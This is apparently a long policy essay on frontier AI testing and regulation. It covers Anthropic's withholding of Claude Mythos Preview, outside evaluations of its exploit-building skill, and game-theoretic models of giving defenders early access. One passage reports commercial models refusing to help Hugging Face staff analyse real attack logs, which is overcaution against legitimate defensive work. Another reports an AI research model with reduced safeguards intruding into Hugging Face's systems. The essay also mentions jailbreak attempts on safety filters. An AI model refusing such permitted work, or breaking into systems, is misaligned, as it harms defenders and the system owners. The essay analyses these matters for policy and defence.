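The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) after a 2023 summit on AI safety. AISI tests advanced models and has usually done so before their release. Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for most of 2026 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Neither body can block a release.

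Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times the funding of CAISI, its American counterpart, and more than three times the staff. OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, but mention none from CAISI. This is only a rough measure of what each centre found, because CAISI may have reported flaws that the companies left out. Transformer also notes that many people think CAISI has some of the best technical staff in Washington.

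On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold the models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, quotes a senior US official who said "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". But Anthropic had said in June that AISI helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Both statements can be true if American testers always went first, but then a short delay in American testing could leave AISI with no time before a launch.

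The White House had a plausible interest in learning about a dangerous American capability before a foreign government did, even a friendly one. But its request meant losing a second opinion from the better-funded institute. In October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, so developers could again share models with AISI before release. According to Reuters' account in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to requests for comment.

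CAISI's year was much more troubled. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI test their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the details had disappeared from the department's website a week later. In June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models while they carried out the executive order. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that some officials believed the order assigned work CAISI was already doing to a new group.

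The centre also lost two directors. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as director, and Transformer reports that hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason. His successor, Chris Fall, left after a few months. CyberScoop reports that Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent institute, then became acting director. In August Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, wrote to Lutnick to ask about the vacancy and the halt in publications.

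On 8 November the Associated Press reported, citing two former government officials who requested anonymity, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in the story, which ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), feared that the government might alter or tone down test results to suit the industry. Others thought that closer ties to Trump could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

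Both effects are possible, and outsiders could not see either while the centre publishes nothing. An informal reporting line does not prove that anyone has changed a finding. But if the White House wanted a favourable result for one company or an unfavourable one for another, the centre would have no permanent director to resist and no regular publications to make the interference obvious.

The centre has very little money for its task. The Associated Press puts its annual budget at $10 million, about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer puts this year's figure at about $15 million because it includes part of a loan from another government fund. Both figures are far below the commitments METR raised in six months.

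### What existing and proposed laws allow

The European Union's AI Act gives a government more power over a frontier model than any other law now in force. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, document their capabilities and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks large enough to affect public health, safety, basic rights or society as a whole across the EU. Just Security complained in April that neither the Act nor its guidance specified how far a company had to reduce these risks or how to measure the result.

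The Act lets a developer's own staff do the testing. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply, asks signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, in addition to their own testing. A developer may skip the outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as one already shown to be acceptable, or if the developer started looking early enough and still could not find qualified evaluators. Few such evaluators exist, so companies could use the second exception quite often.

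Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their sale. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*). However, a developer still doesn't need the Commission's approval to launch a model. The AI Act also exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, so it is much less useful for a model that only the developer's staff can use.

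California and New York rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to have a safety framework and report on the risks of new models. Developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly requires developers to publish their safety rules, and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. According to Just Security, neither law lets the state halt a release or require a particular safeguard.

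Three proposals in Congress would go much further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article by Transformer (December 2026). None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed by 4 December.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Assessment before release | Can the government stop a release? |
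|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | In force, with an unpublished framework | Government tests of cyber skills, if the developer agrees | No |
| EU AI Act | In force | The developer's own tests, plus outside evaluators under the code of practice | It can restrict sales, but developers need no prior approval |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | The developer's own assessment, which it must report | No |
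| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect in January 2027 | The developer's own assessment under its published rules | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed in the House | Federal evaluations, without binding safety standards | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed in the Senate | Federal approval for advanced models | Yes, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes |

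Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the regulator block a model but would not give it binding safety standards to apply. A company might then find it as hard to predict a decision as Anthropic did in June. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so a shortage of staff at the regulator would delay releases. If the regulator instead had to act to block a model, the same shortage would let dangerous models through. Which mistake people prefer will probably depend on whether they worry more about catastrophe or lost benefits.

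The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could probably see models that a developer never intended to release, so this proposal is the most relevant of the three to withheld models. The act would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

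A regulator would also need people who can test the models. Transformer describes a more modest bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would give CAISI a legal basis and raise its funding to $20 million. A permanent legal role would make it harder for an administration to sideline the centre, but would not by itself oblige anyone to follow the centre's advice. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and have the centre license private auditors. Frontier developers would have to hire one of these auditors but could ignore its recommendations.

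### The NSA's two jobs and a proposed remedy

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA helps design the tests and set the threshold, and its director decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside this process has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. If the threshold is too high, the government will miss dangerous models. If a test is faulty, the agency that helped design it will also interpret the result.

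This is harder to accept because the NSA also breaks into foreign systems, so it may want to use the models it assesses. A few days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with companies to give agency staff wide access to the most advanced models. An agency that finds a model useful for its own operations may be reluctant to let others have it, or to tell software makers about every flaw the model finds. No public evidence shows that the NSA has delayed a model for this reason, but the secrecy around the framework would make such a delay almost impossible to detect.

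The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint certain federally funded research centres as assessors. These centres work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. They include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC. They already have secure buildings and specialist staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors check the security of cloud services for government use.

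The second change concerns access. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards for the federal government, would consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for who counts as a trusted partner. The criteria would depend on what an organisation does. A regional hospital network, for example, could find out whether it qualified and, if not, what it would have to do. The government could publish these criteria without revealing anything about its classified tests.

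The research centres would be more financially independent of developers than auditors whom the developers pay, but they would be less insulated from political pressure. The Defense Department, which sponsors several of them, also contains the NSA and has been in a legal fight with Anthropic for most of the year. If one of those centres disagreed with the NSA, it would be contradicting an agency of its own sponsor, probably in a classified report. Congress could reduce this risk by giving the assessors fixed terms, requiring them to send their findings to the relevant committees, and making the government publish at least the conclusion and any dissent.

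## Claude Mythos Preview: who had access and what outsiders could check

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it was already discussing the model with US officials, but the company itself decided to withhold the model and chose who could use it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and wanted defenders to start repairing important software first.

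### From staff use to a public model

Anthropic's staff had been using the model for six weeks before the announcement, and many of the outside partners had been using it for several weeks. Anthropic says in the system card, a document about the model's tests and risks, that it held a 24-hour review before giving staff wide access on 24 February. It had never held such a review before, and wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems.

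Project Glasswing began with eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The credits were for Anthropic's own product, so they probably cost the company less than their face value. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it generated.

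Anthropic said it would report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned from the project, and it published a first update after 45 days. It also said it would publish the details of certain flaws within 135 days of reporting them to the people responsible for the software. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but hoped to release models of the same class once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards on a less capable model first, but did not say how well they would have to work.

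The system card states that Anthropic's safety framework did not require the company to withhold the model. Anthropic had assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, from models that act against their developer's wishes, and from automated research under the framework, and judged the risk of catastrophe to be low. The assessed risks did not include hacking by the model's users, so the framework also gave Anthropic no basis for deciding when to stop withholding the model.

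| Date in 2026 | Who could use a model of this class | What Anthropic said about safeguards against misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff | No public statement |
| 7 April | About 50 organisations | It still had to make progress on them |
| 22 May | The same organisations | No company had made any that were strong enough |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, once they met security requirements | Anthropic had yet to develop the ones it needed |
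| 9 June | The public, through Claude Fable 5 | They were strong enough for general release |

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had the safeguards needed for a general release. A week later, on 9 June, it released Fable 5, the first model of its tier that anyone could use, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that separate AI systems now screened for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry and passed them to a weaker model. It had worked on these filters for months and may have finished testing them that week. Because Anthropic had never said what result would be good enough, outsiders could not tell whether the filters had improved or the company had lowered its standard.

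Anthropic reported some outside tests of the filters. Participants in a bug bounty, which pays for successful attacks, spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Three days after the launch, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw the model for the rest of June.

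The release did not wait for repairs either, since maintainers had patched few of the reported flaws by then.

In October, Anthropic set up three tiers of access to its advanced cyber capabilities and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. Security teams can apply for access.

### The users Anthropic did not choose

At least one group gained access to the model without permission. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's 21 April report that a handful of people in a private online forum had reached the model on the day Anthropic announced it. They had used it regularly since, though not for cybersecurity.

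*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location with help from information about Anthropic's habits that hackers had taken from another company. The Next Web reports that members showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration to prove they had access. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through one of its outside vendors. Bloomberg reported that the group could still use the model, so Anthropic had apparently not stopped them in two weeks.

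David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Lindner also thought China must already have the model, though he offered no direct evidence, reasoning only that if a random forum could get in, a state could too. Still, a developer that withholds a model for safety is also claiming to know who can use it, and Anthropic's list of partners turned out not to cover everyone who had access on the first day.

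### What Anthropic published in April

Most of Anthropic's technical evidence came from its own researchers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that used flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs the code in web pages. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found these flaws, and Mozilla had already patched them. The researchers asked each model to turn the flaws into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control of the program another 29 times.

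The 181 are successful attempts, not different flaws. The target was a test program that imitated part of Firefox without its sandbox, the barrier meant to contain attacks from web pages. An attacker would also have to escape the sandbox to take over a real user's computer. The comparison is still informative because both models faced the same easier target.

Another test covered about 1,000 open-source projects and measured how severely each model could make the programs crash. Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 did not take full control of any.

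Anthropic also hired security contractors to check the model's bug reports. In 89% of 198 cases they gave a flaw the same severity rating as the model, and in 98% they came within one level. This agreement measures how well the model rates severity. It is weak evidence of how often the model reports flaws that don't exist, because the researchers had first asked another copy of Mythos Preview whether each report was real and interesting, and had sent only the most serious ones to the contractors. A model that reported many nonexistent flaws could still score well after this filtering.

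Many of the bugs were memory errors, where a program reads or writes data in the wrong place. A standard tool can confirm these errors automatically, so false alarms matter less than for other kinds of flaw, which have no such simple check. Carlini and colleagues had not yet seen a false report of a memory error in the video software FFmpeg.

Anthropic could describe very few of the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found because maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of them, and it admitted that this made some of its claims hard to verify. It published hashes for some of the rest, but a hash shows only that Anthropic held a particular file when it published the hash, not that the file describes a real flaw.

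### Schneier and Lie's objection

Ten days after the announcement, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Lie likened Anthropic's decision to responsible disclosure. They thought the company was trying to act responsibly, and took its willingness to hold the model back as a sign that it was serious. But they objected that the public could not evaluate the decision, having seen only "a highlight reel of spectacular successes".

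Outsiders particularly wanted to know Mythos Preview's false-alarm rate. Researchers who studied similar models had found that those that catch nearly every real flaw also report convincing but false ones in code that has already been fixed. If Mythos Preview did this too, its users would still need experts to separate real flaws from false alarms. That would weaken the case for withholding it, because a model only experts can use is less dangerous than one anyone can use.

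Schneier and Lie also worried about who was left out. They thought it sensible to start with the biggest software companies, because models do best on widely used code and those companies could patch it before attackers caught up. But attackers with specialist knowledge could still use the model on less familiar software, so Schneier and Lie wanted defenders with the same knowledge to have access too. They doubted that 50 companies could replace the expertise of the whole research community.

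Schneier and Lie's last complaint, a political one, was that a private company with limited staff and money was deciding which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. If it missed a flaw in a hospital's software, patients who had no say in the decision would suffer. Schneier and Lie wanted outside auditing, funded access for researchers, and a rule requiring developers to publish overall performance figures.

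Each new group of users makes the model harder to contain, a risk that their essay does not discuss. Lindner's point about leaks applies to university laboratories as well as to companies. Publishing performance figures carries no comparable risk, because an attacker would learn almost nothing useful from a false-alarm rate.

Schneier and Lie wrote that Mythos Preview had found the Firefox flaws itself and made 181 usable attacks from them. In fact, Opus 4.6 had found the flaws, and the attacks worked only in a test without the browser's main defences. Anthropic's post disclosed the missing sandbox in a footnote. Their small mistake supports their case, because if two security experts can get too strong an impression, other readers probably will too.

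### The false-alarm figures of 22 May

Anthropic answered part of the objection five weeks later, in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Independent security firms, and occasionally Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of those and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were high or critical.

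So about one in eleven serious-looking reports was a false alarm, which is low enough for the reports to be very useful. But the severity ratings looked less accurate than they had in April. Of the 1,587 flaws that turned out to be real, the reviewers thought that 1,094 (69%) deserved a high or critical rating and that the model had exaggerated the severity of the rest. Someone who had read only the April figure of 89% would have expected better, though the two samples may not be comparable.

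These figures cover only the reports that reached a reviewer, so they do not show how many Anthropic threw out earlier or how many real flaws the model missed. Anthropic also passes on favourable comments that readers cannot check. For example, it says Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs with the model and considered its false-alarm rate better than human testers', but does not give the rate.

The 2 June expansion partly addressed the complaint about who was left out, since the new partners included organisations in power, water and healthcare, although Anthropic still chose them all.

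### Tests by outsiders who had the model

The AI Security Institute (AISI) was in a better position than most outsiders to check the model because Anthropic had given it access. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test, one of which required the model to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks of this kind, which no model could complete before April 2025.

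The other test, which AISI calls "The Last Ones", was a simulated attack on a company's network. It has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three out of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not finish a different simulation that involved industrial equipment, though it got stuck on the office computers rather than the industrial ones.

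AISI made the test easier for the model by giving it access to the network, having nobody defend the network, and not penalising it for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had a way in, but could not say how it would do against good defences. This is useful independent confirmation that the model was dangerous, but AISI did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold it or had chosen suitable partners.

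Mozilla tested an early version of Mythos Preview on Firefox. This work led to 271 fixes, which Mozilla announced in April in *The zero-days are numbered*. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, called 271 "an extraordinary number". Earlier work with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148.

Mozilla had changed its method as well as its model, so the difference between 22 and 271 doesn't measure the effect of the new model alone. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that its engineers built software to run many copies of a model at once, each searching one file. The model suggests a flaw, writes a test to trigger it and runs the test, so Mozilla can discard suggestions that fail. Brian Grinstead, one of the engineers, says in Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting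 pipeline on Firefox* that this filters out false alarms very reliably as long as success is clearly defined. Mozilla credits its results to both better models and the better method, and had already found many flaws using the new method with Opus 4.6.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It based these ratings mainly on the type of crash and usually did not try to build an attack. An attacker would normally need to combine several flaws, even high-severity ones, to take over Firefox.

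Outsiders can check some of this. Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for months after a fix, but it made twelve of them public early, including one for a 20-year-old flaw. It also reported that Mythos Preview repeatedly tried to escape the sandbox using a method that had worked for human researchers, but failed because Mozilla had since redesigned that part of the browser. Mozilla's engineers judged that an elite human researcher could have found every flaw they saw. That is still worrying, because few attackers can hire elite researchers.

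### Aisle's tests with smaller models

Most people could not use Mythos Preview, but they could check whether its best-known discoveries needed such a model. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes one attempt by Stanislav Fort of Aisle, a company that sells its own AI system for finding flaws. Fort isolated the code containing flaws that Anthropic had publicised and showed it to smaller, cheaper models with some explanation of what the code did.

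One of the flaws, in the operating system FreeBSD, let an attacker take complete control of a computer over a network. All eight models detected it, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. Only one of the eight fully identified a subtler flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, and another classified the code as safe.

The post acknowledges that Fort had already done part of the work by choosing the right piece of code. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview whole projects to search. To find the FreeBSD flaw in practice, a small model would have to examine thousands of other pieces of code without raising too many false alarms. Fort thinks many cheap models could do this with a good enough system around them, and Aisle sells systems of this kind.

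A reader then suggested showing the models the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort did this three times with each of six models. Only one model recognised every time that the code was now safe, and three reported a flaw every time. Schneier and Lie had raised this problem about AI in general, and the result weakens their own remark that Aisle had replicated many of Anthropic's examples, because a model that also finds the flaw in repaired code may not have understood it.

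The small models were also less inventive at devising attacks. The FreeBSD flaw left room for about 304 bytes of an attacker's instructions, but the attack needed more than 1,000, so Mythos Preview split it across 15 requests. None of the small models proposed this approach. Some proposed other solutions that Fort found plausible but did not test.

Fort later offered stronger evidence about finding flaws. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, he reports that Aisle's full system searched FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished and found three flaws that Anthropic's search had missed, and that FreeBSD's security team confirmed them. This does not show that Aisle would have found everything Mythos Preview did, or that it could have turned the flaws into attacks as easily.

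### Epoch AI's review

In June the research group Epoch AI tried to weigh all the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It treated finding flaws and building attacks as separate skills and reached a different conclusion about each.

To measure how well models build attacks, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single score. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI found that people who had thought the two models were equally good were partly right, because some of the first tests had used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave its partners was much better. When AISI tested that version, it finished the industrial simulation in three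 out of ten attempts, and no other model had finished it.

This score is only partly independent of Anthropic. Much of the jump came from four sets of tests. AISI designed one, Anthropic created another, and Anthropic supported the development of the other two, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Anyone can download the full records of other models' attempts at ExploitBench, but not those of the finished Mythos Preview. Its scores could still be correct, and AISI's results point the same way, but outsiders have fewer ways to find a mistake in the other results.

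Epoch AI was unsure how much Claude Mythos Preview itself helped to find flaws. The number of publicly recorded serious flaws at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in credits at the time, so they may have found more flaws because they were searching harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget.

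The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, could compare Mythos Preview with other AI tools because they had already searched their code with several. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools. But curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find.

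Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype, and that releasing the model widely would have forced people to patch software much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks. Its evidence is strongest on turning flaws into complete attacks, the ability that seems to have worried Anthropic most. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, write that this ability was one of the company's main reasons for restricting the model. Aisle's results on finding flaws therefore don't refute Anthropic's reason for withholding it, though they suggest that some of the publicity about its discoveries was overdone.

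### Caution or marketing

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in April OpenAI's Sam Altman called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Altman runs a competitor, and OpenAI had just withheld its own hacking model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, from the general public. But people who weren't competitors had doubts too. Lindner was unsure how much of the danger was real, and The Decoder reports that other critics accused Anthropic of fearmongering.

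The tests by AISI and Mozilla are good evidence that Anthropic didn't invent the danger. A more plausible criticism is that the model was dangerous but Anthropic also had commercial reasons for withholding it, or for publicizing it so heavily. The announcement attracted enormous attention and introduced some of the world's largest companies to a product they would later pay for. Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve everyone. When it launched Fable 5 in June, it warned that limited capacity might force it to remove the model from ordinary subscriptions for a time. No public evidence shows that this influenced the April decision, but outsiders can't rule it out.

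Anthropic gave up two months of public sales of its best model. It also published facts that a pure sales campaign would probably have left out. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview had failed to build a working attack from one of its most prominent discoveries, and that the FFmpeg flaw was not critical. They added that companies without access could probably find hundreds of flaws with models already on the market, including those of Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic admitted in the system card that, late in its testing, it had found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model.

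A company can be frightened of its model and also see that the fear is good publicity, so evidence of one motive does not disprove the other. The test of responsible disclosure is whether Anthropic would have made the same decision without the publicity. An auditor with access to its internal records could check, for example, whether safety staff recommended restricting the model before anyone planned the announcement.

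A fair comparison could settle more of the argument about the model's abilities. An independent tester would give Mythos Preview and the best public models the same budget and the same unfamiliar code, and count the real flaws, false alarms and working attacks each produced. If the public models did about as well, Anthropic exaggerated. The published comparisons on finding flaws do not hold the budget constant. Anthropic could have arranged such a test in April without giving the model to anyone except the tester.

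## Whether withholding a model gives defenders time

Withholding a dangerous model protects people only if defenders gain more from the delay than attackers do. Economists have studied a similar question about single software flaws. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled a public body such as CERT/CC and a software vendor. The public body decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and the vendor then decides when to release a patch. In this model, the best deadline gives the vendor some time to patch the flaw, but not unlimited time.

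Publishing a software flaw at once leaves every user exposed. Without a deadline, the vendor usually patches later than would be best for society, because it pays for the patch while users suffer most of the damage. A public body that sets the disclosure deadline therefore makes it shorter than the vendor would like, and the vendor works faster to meet it. Arora and colleagues also found that a longer deadline does not always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves without a patch, such as by switching off a feature, the public body can set an even shorter deadline.

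How much time secrecy gives defenders also depends on how easily attackers can find flaws themselves. Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2019) adds a hacker who must spend resources to search for unknown flaws, and concludes that disclosure can be the best policy only when searching takes few resources. AI is making searching easier, so keeping a flaw secret gives defenders less and less time. Landolt and colleagues argue that the advantage defenders could still have is a better AI model than the attackers', and the developer controls who gets that model.

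### A race between patch and exploit

Landolt and colleagues describe the situation as a game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory moves first by choosing a window, which is the number of weeks for which only the defender has the new model. A window of zero means both sides get the model at once. The laboratory can also choose an embargo, which leaves both sides with the previous model for the whole game.

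The defender and the attacker then race over up to three flaws. Each can attempt one step a week. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit (code that uses the flaw to break in), and can then attack every week. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also study it to work out what it fixes. Shipping a tested patch always works, but the chance that any other step succeeds depends on which AI model that side is using.

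An attack does less damage as more users install the patch. The software sector takes about 63 days on average to fix a flaw, according to industry data, so Landolt and colleagues assume that installation takes nine weeks from the day the patch ships. They solve the game backwards from its last week, working out each side's best move given what will follow. They then compare every possible window, subtracting a penalty for each week the laboratory withholds the model.

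Even with equal tools, the attacker has an advantage because they have fewer steps to complete. If a step has a 25% chance of succeeding each week, it takes four weeks on average, and the average total time is the sum of the averages for each step. The table applies this to one flaw, using the paper's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 as the old model and Claude Mythos Preview as the new one. It leaves out the attacker's option of studying the patch.

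| Laboratory's choice | Defender ships a patch after | Attacker has an exploit after | Ahead on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embargo (both have Opus 4.6) | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Release to both (both have Mythos Preview) | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Defender-first access | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model speeds up the defender by three weeks and the attacker by more than four and a half weeks. Users don't install patches any faster, so an attacker who is ready earlier has longer to do damage. In the full game, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and left the defender only slightly better off overall. Under an embargo, the two sides again have equal tools, and the attacker still has less to do than the defender.

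Defender-first access is the only one of the three that gives the defender a better model than the attacker has. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws, the best window was 24 weeks, which cut the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27.

### How much the 80% to 95% result proves

Landolt and colleagues had no direct measurements of how often each AI model completes each step in a week. Instead, they had GPT-5.1 play a panel of five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and estimate the rates from published test results. For example, the panel estimated that Mythos Preview had a 26% weekly chance of building an exploit, compared with 14% for Opus 4.6.

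To allow for errors in the panel's estimates, the researchers drew 150 random sets of rates around them for each of four steps from an older model to a newer one. Defender-first access was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws, depending on the step, with the highest share for Mythos Preview. But the size of the random changes was based on how much the five personas disagreed. Because all five answers came from one language model, they are likely to share errors, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the range of the draws.

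The result would not be very surprising even if the estimates were perfect, because the game assumes that the attacker cannot get the new model, or anything like it, until the laboratory releases it. A defender who receives better tools while the attacker receives nothing can hardly end up worse off, so the result depends mainly on whether the benefit exceeds what the laboratory loses by waiting. Nobody outside the laboratory knows how large that loss is. Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values and found that some period of defender-first access was best for Mythos Preview at every value, though the best length varied with the size of the loss.

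The best length for the window also depends heavily on the number of flaws. It was about 12 weeks with one flaw and 24 with two. Mythos Preview found thousands, which the game is too small to represent. Landolt and colleagues therefore present their result as support for the order of access, not for a particular number of weeks.

They also varied the rates one at a time and found that the defender's speed at writing and testing patches had the most influence on whether attacks succeeded. Helping defenders find flaws faster does less good if they can't fix those flaws.

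### Attackers who don't wait for the release

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, starts from a possibility that Landolt and colleagues leave out, that an attacker shut out of one model may find a substitute by stealing a copy, buying access through an intermediary, training a similar model or using a foreign one. Defenders can look for substitutes too, but a volunteer who maintains a small program has less money than an intelligence agency and cannot steal a model.

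Commey assigns each group a rate at which it finds substitutes for the withheld model. In the paper's main example, sophisticated attackers have a rate of 0.95 a year, an average wait of about 12 and a half months. Defenders who lack access have a rate of 0.70, or about 17 months. After a year of withholding, there is a 61% chance that the attackers have a substitute and a 50% chance that the defenders do. Withholding gives attackers an advantage in access whenever their rate is higher than the defenders', and the advantage grows with the difference between the rates.

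The developer may still be right to withhold the model. Commey separates sophisticated attackers from opportunistic ones, who would misuse a model if it were easy to get but would not go to much trouble to find a substitute. Withholding delays opportunistic attackers the most, and a public release gives them almost the whole benefit of the new model. If there are many of them, withholding can be right even though it helps an intelligence agency relative to a volunteer. It can also be right if attackers can do much more with the model than defenders can.

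In the extreme case, where an attacker already has an equally good model, withholding a model does not hinder that attacker and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Commey concludes that a developer could then justify withholding it only by the other misuse this prevents, or by the risk of an irreversible release.

An incident in July 2026 shows how a defender can get less help from AI than an attacker. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into parts of its systems. Its staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but according to Commey, the commercial models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that they ran themselves. OpenAI later identified one of its own internal research models, running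 with reduced safeguards during a test, as the main cause of the intrusion. The restrictions on the commercial models slowed Hugging Face down, although refusing a request is different from withholding a model, and open weights would not necessarily have prevented the attack.

Commey also compared four policies: keeping the model under the developer's control, giving defenders a head start before a public release, publishing the weights with safeguards, and publishing them with almost no safeguards. In the main example, the head start did best, narrowly ahead of open weights with safeguards. Commey then tried 2,048 other combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards did best in 44% of them, the head start in 31%, developer control in 18%, and open weights with almost no safeguards in 7%.

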